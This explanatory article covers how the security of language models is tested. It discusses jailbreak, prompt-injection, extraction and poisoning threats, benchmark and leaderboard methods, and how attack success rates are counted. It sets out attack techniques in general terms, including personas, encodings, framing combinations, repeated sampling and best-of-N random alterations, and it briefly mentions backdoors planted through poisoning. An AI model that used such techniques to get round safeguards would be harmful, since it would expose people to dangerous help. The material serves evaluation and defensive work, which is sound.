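# How the security of large language models is tested: why benchmarks disagree, what red-teaming reports show, and the case for repeated testing over time

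## What does a security test of a language model consist of?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to produce more of it. Such models now answer questions, write software and operate other programs on a user's behalf. Developers do not want a model to help with everything, so they train it to refuse certain requests. They also filter its inputs and outputs, monitor its use, and close the accounts of people who abuse it. These measures are the model's safeguards. A security test measures how well the model and its safeguards resist deliberate attempts to get past them.

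Security testing differs from general safety testing because it involves a deliberate attacker. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the wider field, lists robustness to attack alongside toxic language, bias, ethics and truthfulness as things an evaluation may examine. A good result under ordinary use is a poor guide to the result under attack. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate, a general safety benchmark, but every model in the comparison did worse when given adversarial prompts.

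### The threats

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, and the attacker is the user. In prompt injection, the user is the victim. An attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model obeys them when it reads the material on the user's behalf. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" for any case where a system treats an attacker's content as instructions, so a jailbreak can be one kind of injection. The narrower sense is more useful for testing because it identifies the attacker and the victim.

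Both matter more once the model is an agent, meaning it can call tools such as an email client or a terminal. A filter may still catch the bad text that a jailbroken chatbot produces, but an agent may already have sent the message or deleted the file.

Extraction attacks try to obtain information. Models memorise some of their training text, especially passages that are rare or repeated many times, and the right prompts can make a model reproduce those passages. Private data can also leak from conversation logs, a company's document store, or the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model). Each route needs its own defence, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out, so a test for extraction has to specify where the data is stored.

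Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the material the model learns from, sometimes to plant a backdoor, a trigger that sets off bad behaviour later. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, place poisoning mainly in training and fine-tuning, and jailbreaks and prompt injection at deployment. They mention attacks that degraded a medical model's answers by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training tokens (word fragments).

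The stage at which an attack happens probably explains much of what benchmarks cover. Anyone with an account can try jailbreaks on a finished model, whereas a test for poisoning usually requires some control over the training data. Jailbreaks have also been studied far more than prompt injection. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, looked for every benchmark paper on jailbreaks, prompt injection or hallucination (confident falsehood) between November 2022 and November 2024. They found 12 on jailbreaks and six on prompt injection. The other research papers they gathered for comparison included 246 on jailbreaks and 33 on prompt injection. Agents have since drawn more attention. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogue 40 benchmarks of agent safety and find that the number grew fastest in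 2025. Prompt injection is one of the ten kinds of risk they track.

### One test in five parts

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot for readers of detective novels and has trained it never to reveal the culprit. A team wants to know how reliably the chatbot follows this rule.

The team begins with **base requests**, which are the forbidden questions in plain form, before anyone disguises them. The team asks "Who is the murderer in *The Lamplighter's Will*?" and the same question about 99 other novels. The choice of novels matters because if some contain no murder, the chatbot can answer those questions honestly without breaking any rule, and a careless team will record the answers as failures.

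The team then chooses an **attack**, a procedure for trying to get a different answer from the model. The team might rewrite each question as a note from a proofreader who needs to check the last chapter, or it might keep the wording and change the system's settings. Sending the question without an attack gives a baseline.

The **target** is the chatbot together with its settings, which the model's name does not specify. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes the system prompt, the maximum response length, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A commercial product also has filters, so a team that tests the publisher's website is testing a different target from a team that tests the bare model.

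A **judge** then decides whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another language model. A rule that searches for the culprit's name is quick and inexpensive to run, but it will flag "I can't tell you whether Edith did it" as a leak and miss "look closely at the vicar's sister". Both kinds of error affect the score directly.

Last, a **counting rule** turns a hundred verdicts into one number. If the team sends each question once and the judge finds 20 leaks, the attack success rate (ASR) is 20%. If the team sends each question ten times and counts any novel that leaks at least once, the ASR can rise a lot even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues observe, an ASR is the share of the attacker's goals (here, novels) that were achieved. It doesn't measure the share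 of individual attempts that worked unless each goal got only one attempt.

### What the score estimates

The 20% was measured on one hundred questions on one occasion, but the publisher wants to know what will happen when real readers try to spoil real novels. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug and 40% on the old one are alive after three years. Those percentages were measured in the people in the trial, but a doctor who calls the new drug better is making a claim about patients in general. The trial's percentages are estimates of survival rates in that wider group, which nobody observes directly.

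To specify what an attack success rate (ASR) estimates, they adapt the threat model from computer security, which describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Their probabilistic version has three components, written (*s*, 𝒟, *C*).

- The success criteria, *s*, define which responses truly count as undesirable for a given base request. They play the part of an ideal judge, such as an expert applying a written policy.
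- The goal distribution, 𝒟, describes which base requests attackers make and how often.
- The conditions, *C*, set out the attacker's constraints, resources and information, for instance whether the attacker can practise on the target itself or only on some other model.

Write *P* for a base request, τ for the attack, *L* for the target with its settings, and *J* for the judge. When each goal gets a single attempt and a single response, the unseen quantity α and the score are:

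α = probability that *s*(*L*(τ(*P*)); *P*) = 1, with *P* drawn from 𝒟

ASR = (1/*n*) × the sum of *J*(*L*(τ(*Pᵢ*)); *Pᵢ*) over the *n* base requests in the test

The second line has the same form as the first, but it replaces 𝒟 with a finite list of requests and *s* with a fallible judge. The conditions *C* do not appear as a symbol, but they limit which attacks τ the attacker can build.

Each substitution can introduce error. The familiar source of error is chance. If the team had picked its hundred novels at random, 20 leaks would be compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 29%, at 95% confidence. Testing more novels would narrow that range but would not fix a list that represents the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests against OpenAI's actual policy, all of which a published test set had filed under forbidden political activities. Answering one of them would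 clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed.

A definition can also be precise but useless. In their example, a test counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any judge could apply that rule without error.

Scores can be meaningfully compared only if they meet two conditions. First, the underlying quantities they measure must be comparable, unlike two-year survival on one drug and three-year survival on another. Second, each score must be a valid measurement of its own quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak studies seldom spell out their success criteria, and that both papers and their code often leave unclear how the ASR was computed. Without these details, readers cannot check either condition.

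The weakest part of the scheme is the goal distribution 𝒟, because nobody has complete data on attackers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests a partial remedy, which is to multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in logs of real conversations. In a trial on one model, categories of harm that all had refusal rates above 80% differed by orders of magnitude in estimated exposure. This method works for everyday misuse but helps much less with rare, capable attackers, who may not appear in the logs at all. For those attackers, a tester still has to choose a goal distribution and justify it.

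None of this is necessary when the aim is only to find out whether a failure is possible, because a single failure, such as one leaked ending, proves that it is. Red teaming, the deliberate attempt by people or programs to make a system fail, often has only that aim.

### From AdvBench to the leaderboards

The best-known early test is AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions from 2023. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that it contains 520 instructions. Such a list supplies the base requests but leaves most of the other choices to whoever uses it.

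The benchmarks of 2024 fixed more of those choices. HarmBench provided a standard framework for automated red teaming; the version in Stanford's HELM Safety suite has 321 prompts and uses a language model as judge. JailbreakBench was designed as an open benchmark of robustness to jailbreaks. StrongREJECT focused on the judge, grading whether a response would actually help the person asking. AgentDojo tested prompt injection against agents with tools.

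In 2025 testers drew on more expertise and made far more attempts. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 expert-written adversarial prompts on national security and public safety, each with its own marking scheme. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs red-teaming contests, held a month-long public contest with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful agent behaviours. In October MLCommons (2025), an industry consortium, released version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark that also covers models that can read images.

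The leaderboards of 2026 apply one procedure to many models and add new models as developers release them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that FAR.AI, a research organisation, opened its leaderboard in July to find out what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the testers collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. All the attacks are static, meaning that the testers set them in advance and do not revise them after seeing the target's responses. The headline figure is the number of universal jailbreaks, defined as single combinations that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous fields,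 such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, and the company keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. Its pages on chemical and biological misuse give the probability that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. The newest list, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), dates from December 1 and combines four public evaluations with its own adversarial test. It gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. Rankings on these lists therefore measure different things.

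### How many benchmarks there are, and how few anyone shares

Early on, developers and others used only a few of the available safety tests to evaluate leading models. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, cites a count by Paul Röttger's group of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which 12 had been used this way as of March 2024. Of the 24 prominent models in the paper's own table, only three had a complete and current public result on HarmBench.

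*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), the revised version of that review, covers 144 open datasets as of December 2024. Most of them concern bias, toxicity and other matters besides security, but the review counts 13 built around jailbreaks since August 2023. It also examines 29 model releases from a popular ranking in July 2024. Thirteen reported no safety evaluation. The other 16 used 14 open datasets between them, six of them only once. Eleven of the 16 relied on undisclosed data, so outsiders cannot rerun those tests.

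Newer catalogues are larger. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) lists 195 benchmarks, and Yu and colleagues review 210. The totals of 102, 144, 195 and 210 are not a reliable measure of growth, because each team decided for itself what counted as "safety". The catalogues also disagree about whether the number of new datasets rose or fell in 2024. Röttger and colleagues count 59 that year, up from 43 in 2023, while Solanke finds that the number peaked in 2023 and fell by 18% the year after.

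They agree more on what the tests are like. Yu and colleagues find that 81% of the tests examine only risks that the designers had defined in advance, and that 79% rely on pass-or-fail rates, which count a trivial failure the same as a serious one. In Solanke's catalogue, 165 of the 195 benchmarks are in English only, and 137 have stale code repositories. The benchmarks in the catalogue also use "attack success rate" for several different measurements. Some count every success, others count distinct strategies, and others grade severity.

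Two teams that use the same benchmark may still run different tests. Chu and colleagues had two researchers install and run the public code for the benchmarks in their study, with a limit of four hours for setup and debugging. Only 39% of the repositories worked without modification. One common cause of failure was that developers had not recorded which version of a software library the code needed, so a later update broke it. Each new user then has to fix the code, and their fixes can differ in ways that change the results.

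## Why do security benchmarks disagree about the same models?

The three leaderboards of 2026 differ in their headline scores, their attacks and the models they cover.

| Leaderboard | Headline score | Attacks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Leaderboard, by Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI | Number of universal jailbreaks found | Static combinations of 67 techniques | Seven closed models behind their developers' filters, tested in June and July 2026 |
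| Frontier Hazard Tracker, by Gray Swan | Chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards | Single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks | 54 models on the chemical and biological tests, the newest from November 2026 |
| Safety Index, by Artificial Analysis | Refusals of harmful requests combined with answers to harmless ones | Four public evaluations and a set of common adversarial techniques | Closed models through the developer's own service, open-weight models without safety classifiers |

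FAR.AI's testers built their attacks from 67 techniques. Of these, 23 place the harmful request inside a framing, and the other 44 strengthen or disguise the request, for example by adding a persona or putting the text into a code. The testers used these attacks to pursue 360 goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

Trying all 1,500 combinations on every goal would have taken 540,000 runs per model, so Timm and colleagues screened them in three stages. Each combination first faced eight goals per domain. If it worked on at least half, it went on to 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, to the full 72. A combination that succeeded on more than 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. (Elsewhere they write "at least 75%", which matters only for a combination that succeeded on exactly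 54 goals.)

Grok 4.5 did worst, with 63 universal jailbreaks among the 1,000 random combinations and 385 among the 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 18 and 231, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had none. Grok looks 3.5 times as bad as Gemini under the random attacks but only 1.7 times as bad under the expert's, so the choice of attacks changes the size of the gap even within one leaderboard. The weak points were mostly the same under both kinds of attack. Across the ten pairings of Grok and Gemini with the five domains, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order.

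A model that scores zero may still have many universal jailbreaks. Finding none in 1,000 random draws is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. With more than 100 million possible combinations, a rate of 0.4% would leave hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks undiscovered. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore calls the leaderboard a floor and says that a model with no universal jailbreak on it "is not certified secure".

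Gray Swan's tracker went public on December 1, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Gray Swan reports that, among newer models, a single attempt breaks GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons. The figures are 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

Both leaderboards therefore rank OpenAI's models ahead of Google's, though this compares the developers rather than specific models, because each leaderboard covers a different generation. (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol are different models.) The lead varies a lot in size. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for OpenAI's models and hundreds for Google's, whereas Gray Swan's break rates for Gemini 4 Neon are only about two to four times those for the GPT-6.2 models. Google may have improved its safeguards in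 between. Even if it hadn't, the scores would differ, because an average over attempts can stay low while a few attacks work nearly every time. For example, only 2% of FAR.AI's random combinations were universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Two suites, six shared models

Benchmarks are easier to compare when they test the same models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, collected results for six models from two Stanford test suites, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench. HELM Safety consists of five tests, including HarmBench and XSTest. Higher scores are better.

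| Model | HELM Safety average | HarmBench | XSTest | AIR-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

The two averages rank the models in the same order, except that Gemini and Llama tie in HELM Safety. But Grok-4 looks only slightly behind the leaders on the HELM average and less than half as safe as GPT-5 on AIR-Bench.

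Most of the disagreement comes from averaging. The HELM Safety figure is the plain mean of five tests, and on four of them all six models score at least 0.92. HarmBench is the only one that clearly separates the models, so a gap of 58 points there shrinks to 14 in the average. One of the other four, BBQ, measures social bias rather than resistance to attackers.

### The threat being tested

Which model scores as safest can depend on the kind of harm tested. The Future of Life Institute lists GPT-5 ahead of Claude on AIR-Bench's system and operational risks, 0.98 to 0.81, but Claude ahead on content safety, 0.88 to 0.83. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that scores varied more between topics than between models. The models' average safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, while the average across all models was 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on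 privacy and impersonation. A benchmark's designers can therefore make all the models look safer or less safe through their choice of topics, even if they test each topic well.

In FAR.AI's tests, the expert's combinations produced no universal jailbreak in biology on Grok 4.5, even though it was the weakest model overall. A leaderboard that covered only biology and those 500 attacks would have ranked it level with Claude and GPT.

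Results also depend on how hard testers push the models. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, a 2025 workshop paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, tested ten commercial models. Direct requests succeeded 33.8% of the time, and one published attack raised that to 86.0%. *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study (Conley and Chang, 2026), tested closed models with single prompts and with conversations of several turns, and the two methods ranked the models differently. In a separate Cisco study, researchers needed at most five turns to get information about biological weapons from major chatbots, with success rates of up to 88% (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*).

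Some benchmarks share a name but differ in how hard they test a model. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to its requests. HELM sends the requests directly and uses a different judge, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page explains. Grok-4's 0.40 in the table is therefore a score on undisguised harmful requests. The number of items also varies. The AIMS Lab lists 400 for HELM's version, which had 321 when HELM Safety came out in 2024. FORTRESS, the set of expert-written prompts by Knight and colleagues, also exists in several versions. The original uses four to seven yes-or-no questions to mark each response. Artificial Analysis runs a version it calls FORTRESS-AA, and the workshop paper used 180 of the 500 prompts.

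Testers can also disagree because they define success differently. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four gave its testers a feasible plan for a serious attack in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). A few months later FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT.

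These findings are compatible. GAO's testers needed only one success per platform and had hours to get it, while FAR.AI needed a single reusable attack that worked on at least 54 of 72 goals. A well-defended model can therefore fail GAO's test and pass FAR.AI's. GAO's test also can't rank the four platforms, because GAO randomly assigned each one to only one of two scenarios. Its result is best read as evidence about determined attackers with one plan in mind, and FAR.AI's as evidence about reusable, low-effort attacks.

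### The model alone or the whole system

FAR.AI sends its attacks through the developers' commercial interfaces, so it tests each model together with any filters the developer has added. All seven models it tests are closed, meaning that outsiders can use but not download them.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an attacker can run it on a private machine without the filters its developer may offer. Artificial Analysis therefore runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, and tests closed models through the developer's own service. It says this simulates how "a motivated actor" could use each model.

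That choice is reasonable if the question is what a motivated attacker can get. It is less helpful to a company that wants to build a customer-service bot on an open model and add its own filters. The ranking compares a bare model with a complete system, so the open model may look worse than the company's product would be. Artificial Analysis says the index should help users pick suitable models, so companies like this are part of its audience. It also publishes a separate ranking of open-weight models, which avoids the mismatch because every model in it runs under the same conditions.

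FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), which examined the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, shows how vulnerable a bare model can be. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, and a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without changes. The model is not among the seven on FAR.AI's July leaderboard, so a reader who took that list for the whole market would miss one of the weakest models FAR.AI had tested that year.

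Developers have also mixed up models and systems in their own reports. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 analysis from FAR.AI, found that OpenAI had published results for its o1 model both before and after adding safeguards. Anthropic had published results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but had not clearly defined that term or published results for the finished product. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the finished product, so comparing it with Anthropic's results would have meant comparing a protected Gemini with an unprotected Claude.

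### Versions and settings

FAR.AI tested four models in the week of June 29 and three newer ones in the week of July 13, with settings that varied slightly between models. In the first screening, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level, meaning they reasoned less before answering, while Grok and Gemini ran at high. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium setting probably put Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, though they still came out best. The response limit was 128,000 tokens for these two models and about 8,000 for Gemini and the models tested in the first week. A short limit could cut off a response before its harmful part, but the testers saw possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

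Rankings rarely show choices of this kind. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page records that HELM runs the test without a system prompt, whereas nearly every commercial chatbot has one. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* that results also depended on language, medium and evaluation scheme.

### Are the prompts really harmful?

Chu and others compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models in a separate paper from *Benchmark of Benchmarks*. They used 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of activity that AI companies' policies prohibit. The set includes the ten "political" prompts from the previous section, only one of which would clearly have led a model to break OpenAI's policy.

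Chouldechova and colleagues became suspicious because models answered so many of these prompts without any attack. The share judged successful ranged from 31% to 52% across models and reached 80% to 94% in some categories. One of those categories, adult content, included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. The original paper had concluded that jailbreaks were especially successful on political activities, at over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conclusion misleading, and the ten prompts support their view. A model that refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine would have an attack success rate of 90% while arguably following the policy.

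Harmless prompts can also create a difference between two equally secure models. Let *h* be the share of prompts that are actually harmless, *a* the share of truly harmful prompts on which the attack succeeds, and *b* the share of harmless prompts that the model answers. If the judge counts every answer as a success, then

score = (1 − *h*) × *a* + *h* × *b*

Suppose 30% of a benchmark's prompts are harmless, and two models each comply with 10% of the harmful ones. One model answers 95% of the harmless prompts and the other only 40%. If every answer counts as a successful attack, their attack success rates are about 36% and 19%. The second model looks almost twice as secure only because it answers fewer harmless prompts.

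FAR.AI took more care over this. Half of its goals are technical requests whose harm does not depend on a stated motive. Two outside experts rated each of these requests on whether it made scientific sense, how harmful it was, and whether someone could rephrase it innocently. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where much of the knowledge has ordinary uses. Timm and colleagues respond partly by noting that every model refused almost every request in those two domains when no attack was used. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since an overcautious model would also refuse harmless chemistry questions. The 75% threshold is a better safeguard, because a few doubtful prompts among 72 are unlikely to make a poor attack count as universal.

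### Credit for answering harmless requests

A model that refused every request would never be jailbroken, and benchmarks differ in how they account for this. FAR.AI's count excludes harmless requests. HELM Safety includes XSTest, which pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar questions that are dangerous. Artificial Analysis's headline score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

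The weight a benchmark gives to refusing harmful requests, relative to answering harmless ones, can decide the ranking. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. With equal weights, B wins, 92.5 to 84. If refusals get 80% of the weight, A wins, 92.4 to 91. A takes the lead once that weight passes roughly 76%. The correct weight depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with an unnecessary refusal, so no experiment can find it. A hospital and a site for teenagers might reasonably choose different weights.

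In the table of six models, Grok-4 has the lowest HarmBench score but matches GPT-5 on XSTest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best XSTest score. Giving more credit for helpfulness would therefore bring the models closer together. Artificial Analysis limits disagreement over what counts as harmful by testing only for harms that almost everyone condemns. Its "Safety Index" leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy for now, so the score is easier to defend but narrower than its name suggests.

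### Scoring several things at once

Security Cube, a framework from May 2026, replaces the single score with seven measures for attacks, three for defences and four for judges. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply these measures to 13 attacks, five defences and four automated judges. Besides the attack success rate, they look at whether an attack works consistently from run to run, whether it transfers to other models, and how it affects the model's internal workings. They report that the fuller results often contradict conclusions drawn from the success rate alone.

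One reason is that an attack can have a high success rate in one experiment and then fail to reproduce. Another is that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit different weaknesses, so fixing one would not fix the other. In FAR.AI's data, random jailbreaks mostly worked in a single domain, while many of the expert's jailbreaks worked in three or more. Two models with the same number of universal jailbreaks could therefore need very different repairs.

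The fourteen measures do not produce a ranking, so a buyer or regulator who needs one still has to decide which measures matter. Xu and colleagues also assume an attacker who cannot retrain the model or write the opening of its answer. An attacker can do both with a downloaded model, so Security Cube is more informative about closed models than open ones.

### Is it partly a measure of capability?

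Richard Ren and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety scores partly reflect a model's general capability. If they are right, some benchmarks would show steady progress on safety because models were becoming more capable, and a developer could rise in the rankings without improving its safeguards. Conley and Chang raise the same problem with attack success rates from single prompts. They say meta-analyses have linked these rates to growing capability rather than real progress on safety.

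A model that reasons well may be harder to break because it is more likely to notice that an elaborate request is a trick. This fits FAR.AI's observation about reasoning levels and Gray Swan's figures for OpenAI's two November models, in which the flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, has slightly lower break rates than the cheaper Sol. But greater ability can also help the attacker. FAR.AI used at most one encoding or similar transformation per attack because models tended not to understand prompts with several, and a model that could decode more of them would be open to more attacks.

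But capability doesn't explain most of the differences between developers. Grok-4 was xAI's flagship in 2025 and came last on both Stanford suites. All four models in FAR.AI's main comparison were also flagships, yet two had many universal jailbreaks and two had none. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. Conley and Chang also found that single-turn and multi-turn scores rank the models differently, which wouldn't happen if both measured only capability.

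A proper test would compare models of different ability with the same safeguards, or the same model with different safeguards. Correlations across the industry can't separate the two explanations, because companies with very capable models may also spend more on protecting them. Artificial Analysis now plots its safety scores and refusal rates against its measure of intelligence, so readers can see whether they rise with intelligence, but the plots don't show the cause.

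## How does the way successes are counted change the score?

Two teams can test the same model with the same requests and the same judge and still report very different attack success rates if one allows the attacker one try per request and the other allows a hundred.

The one-shot success rate is the ASR when each request gets one attempt and one response. Under the other common rule, success within *k* attempts, a request counts as broken if any of *k* attempts succeeds. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

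probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If the detective-novel chatbot leaks a culprit 1% of the time, a reader who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the name, and one who asks 500 times has a more than 99% chance.

A test contains many requests, each with its own *p*. The score within *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ over all of them, so it can't be calculated from the average *p* alone. In an invented example, model A complies with each harmful request 1% of the time, while model B always complies with 2% of the requests and never with the rest.

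| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 2% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 2% |

With one attempt per request, attacks succeed twice as often against B as against A, but by the third attempt they succeed more often against A. The first ranking is correct for an attacker who tries once, and the second for an attacker who can try three times. The two models also need different repairs, because B's developer can list the requests on which the model fails and fix them, while A has a small weakness on every request.

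Reversals like this happen with real attacks. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran two attacks against GPT-4.1-mini on HarmBench. The attack that randomly changes characters in a request was weaker than the other with one attempt but stronger by the fifteenth.

Repeated attempts can also change which of two defences looks better. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. The first had the model check each request before answering it and stopped 99.8% of individual attempts. The second, a separate classifier that screened requests, stopped 95.6%. With 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, the attacker succeeded at least once on 12 requests under the first defence and 10 under the second. If the failures had been spread evenly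 across requests, the formula would give about 18 and 99. The classifier must therefore have failed repeatedly on the same few requests, like model B.

### A single response against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and others, which compared two ways of attacking Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang's team's new method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The older method, GCG, searches for a string of text to add to the request. Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31, and Huang's team concluded that their method was more effective.

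The two scores come from different counting rules. For the new method, the team tried 49 settings and took eight responses at each, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge graded only that one. For GCG, the team ran 500 search steps, and the judge graded one response to the final prompt. So 0.89 is roughly the share of requests on which at least one of 392 responses worked, and 0.31 is the share on which a single response worked. If each response had a 1% chance of working, at least one of 392 would work 98% of the time.

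Chouldechova and colleagues call this a comparison of different quantities. Using more requests or a better judge would make each measurement more precise, but it wouldn't make the two comparable. They suggest a fairer test, in which GCG is also scored on its best result among 392 of the prompts it built along the way. The new method might still win that test, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell.

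They also checked how much of the effect came from the settings themselves by collecting 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting, using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The one-shot success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the rate of success within 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes largely offset each other in the one-shot average, but a request whose chance of success rises from 0% to 3% per attempt has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts.

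This makes plain repetition a strong attack. Chu and others compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 attempts per request, but sent the undisguised requests only once, as a baseline. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline score was 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same undisguised requests 50 times each, at a high temperature, the score was 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on this model, and most had scored below 0.6.

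Most of the 17 methods probably did worse than asking the same question 50 times would have done. The two teams used different judges, but that probably doesn't explain all of the gap between 0.83 and 0.6. Some of the 160 requests are harmless, which raises every score, but both experiments included them. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack and counts success within *k* attempts show that it beats repeating the same question.

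Papers can also use the same label for different scores. Chu and others use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds, while another well-known paper uses it for the success rate of the single best variant. Suppose a tester tries two disguises on ten novels. The first gets the model to name the culprit in four novels, and the second in four others. The "Top-1" score is 80% by the first definition and 40% by the second. FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks is closer to the second definition, since a single combination has to work on most of the requests.

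### How success grows with more attempts

The best-known measurements come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers made small random changes to the text of 159 HarmBench requests, trying new versions of each until one worked or they reached 10,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words, 41% when given up to 100 altered versions, and 78% when given up to 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% with the same limit of 10,000. People reviewed every response that the automatic judge flagged, but they counted partial help as a success.

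The jump from 0.6% to 41% has two causes, because the requests were both altered and sent more times. To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues also sent the plain requests 500 times. Altering the requests worked 3.5 times as well as repeating them unchanged on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 22 times as well on GPT-4o. When the researchers took a prompt that had worked and sent it again, it produced a harmful response only about 20% of the time.

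They found that the results roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

where *N* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text. The models are now long out of date, so the percentages are history, but testers still use the idea of forecasting a large attack from a small one.

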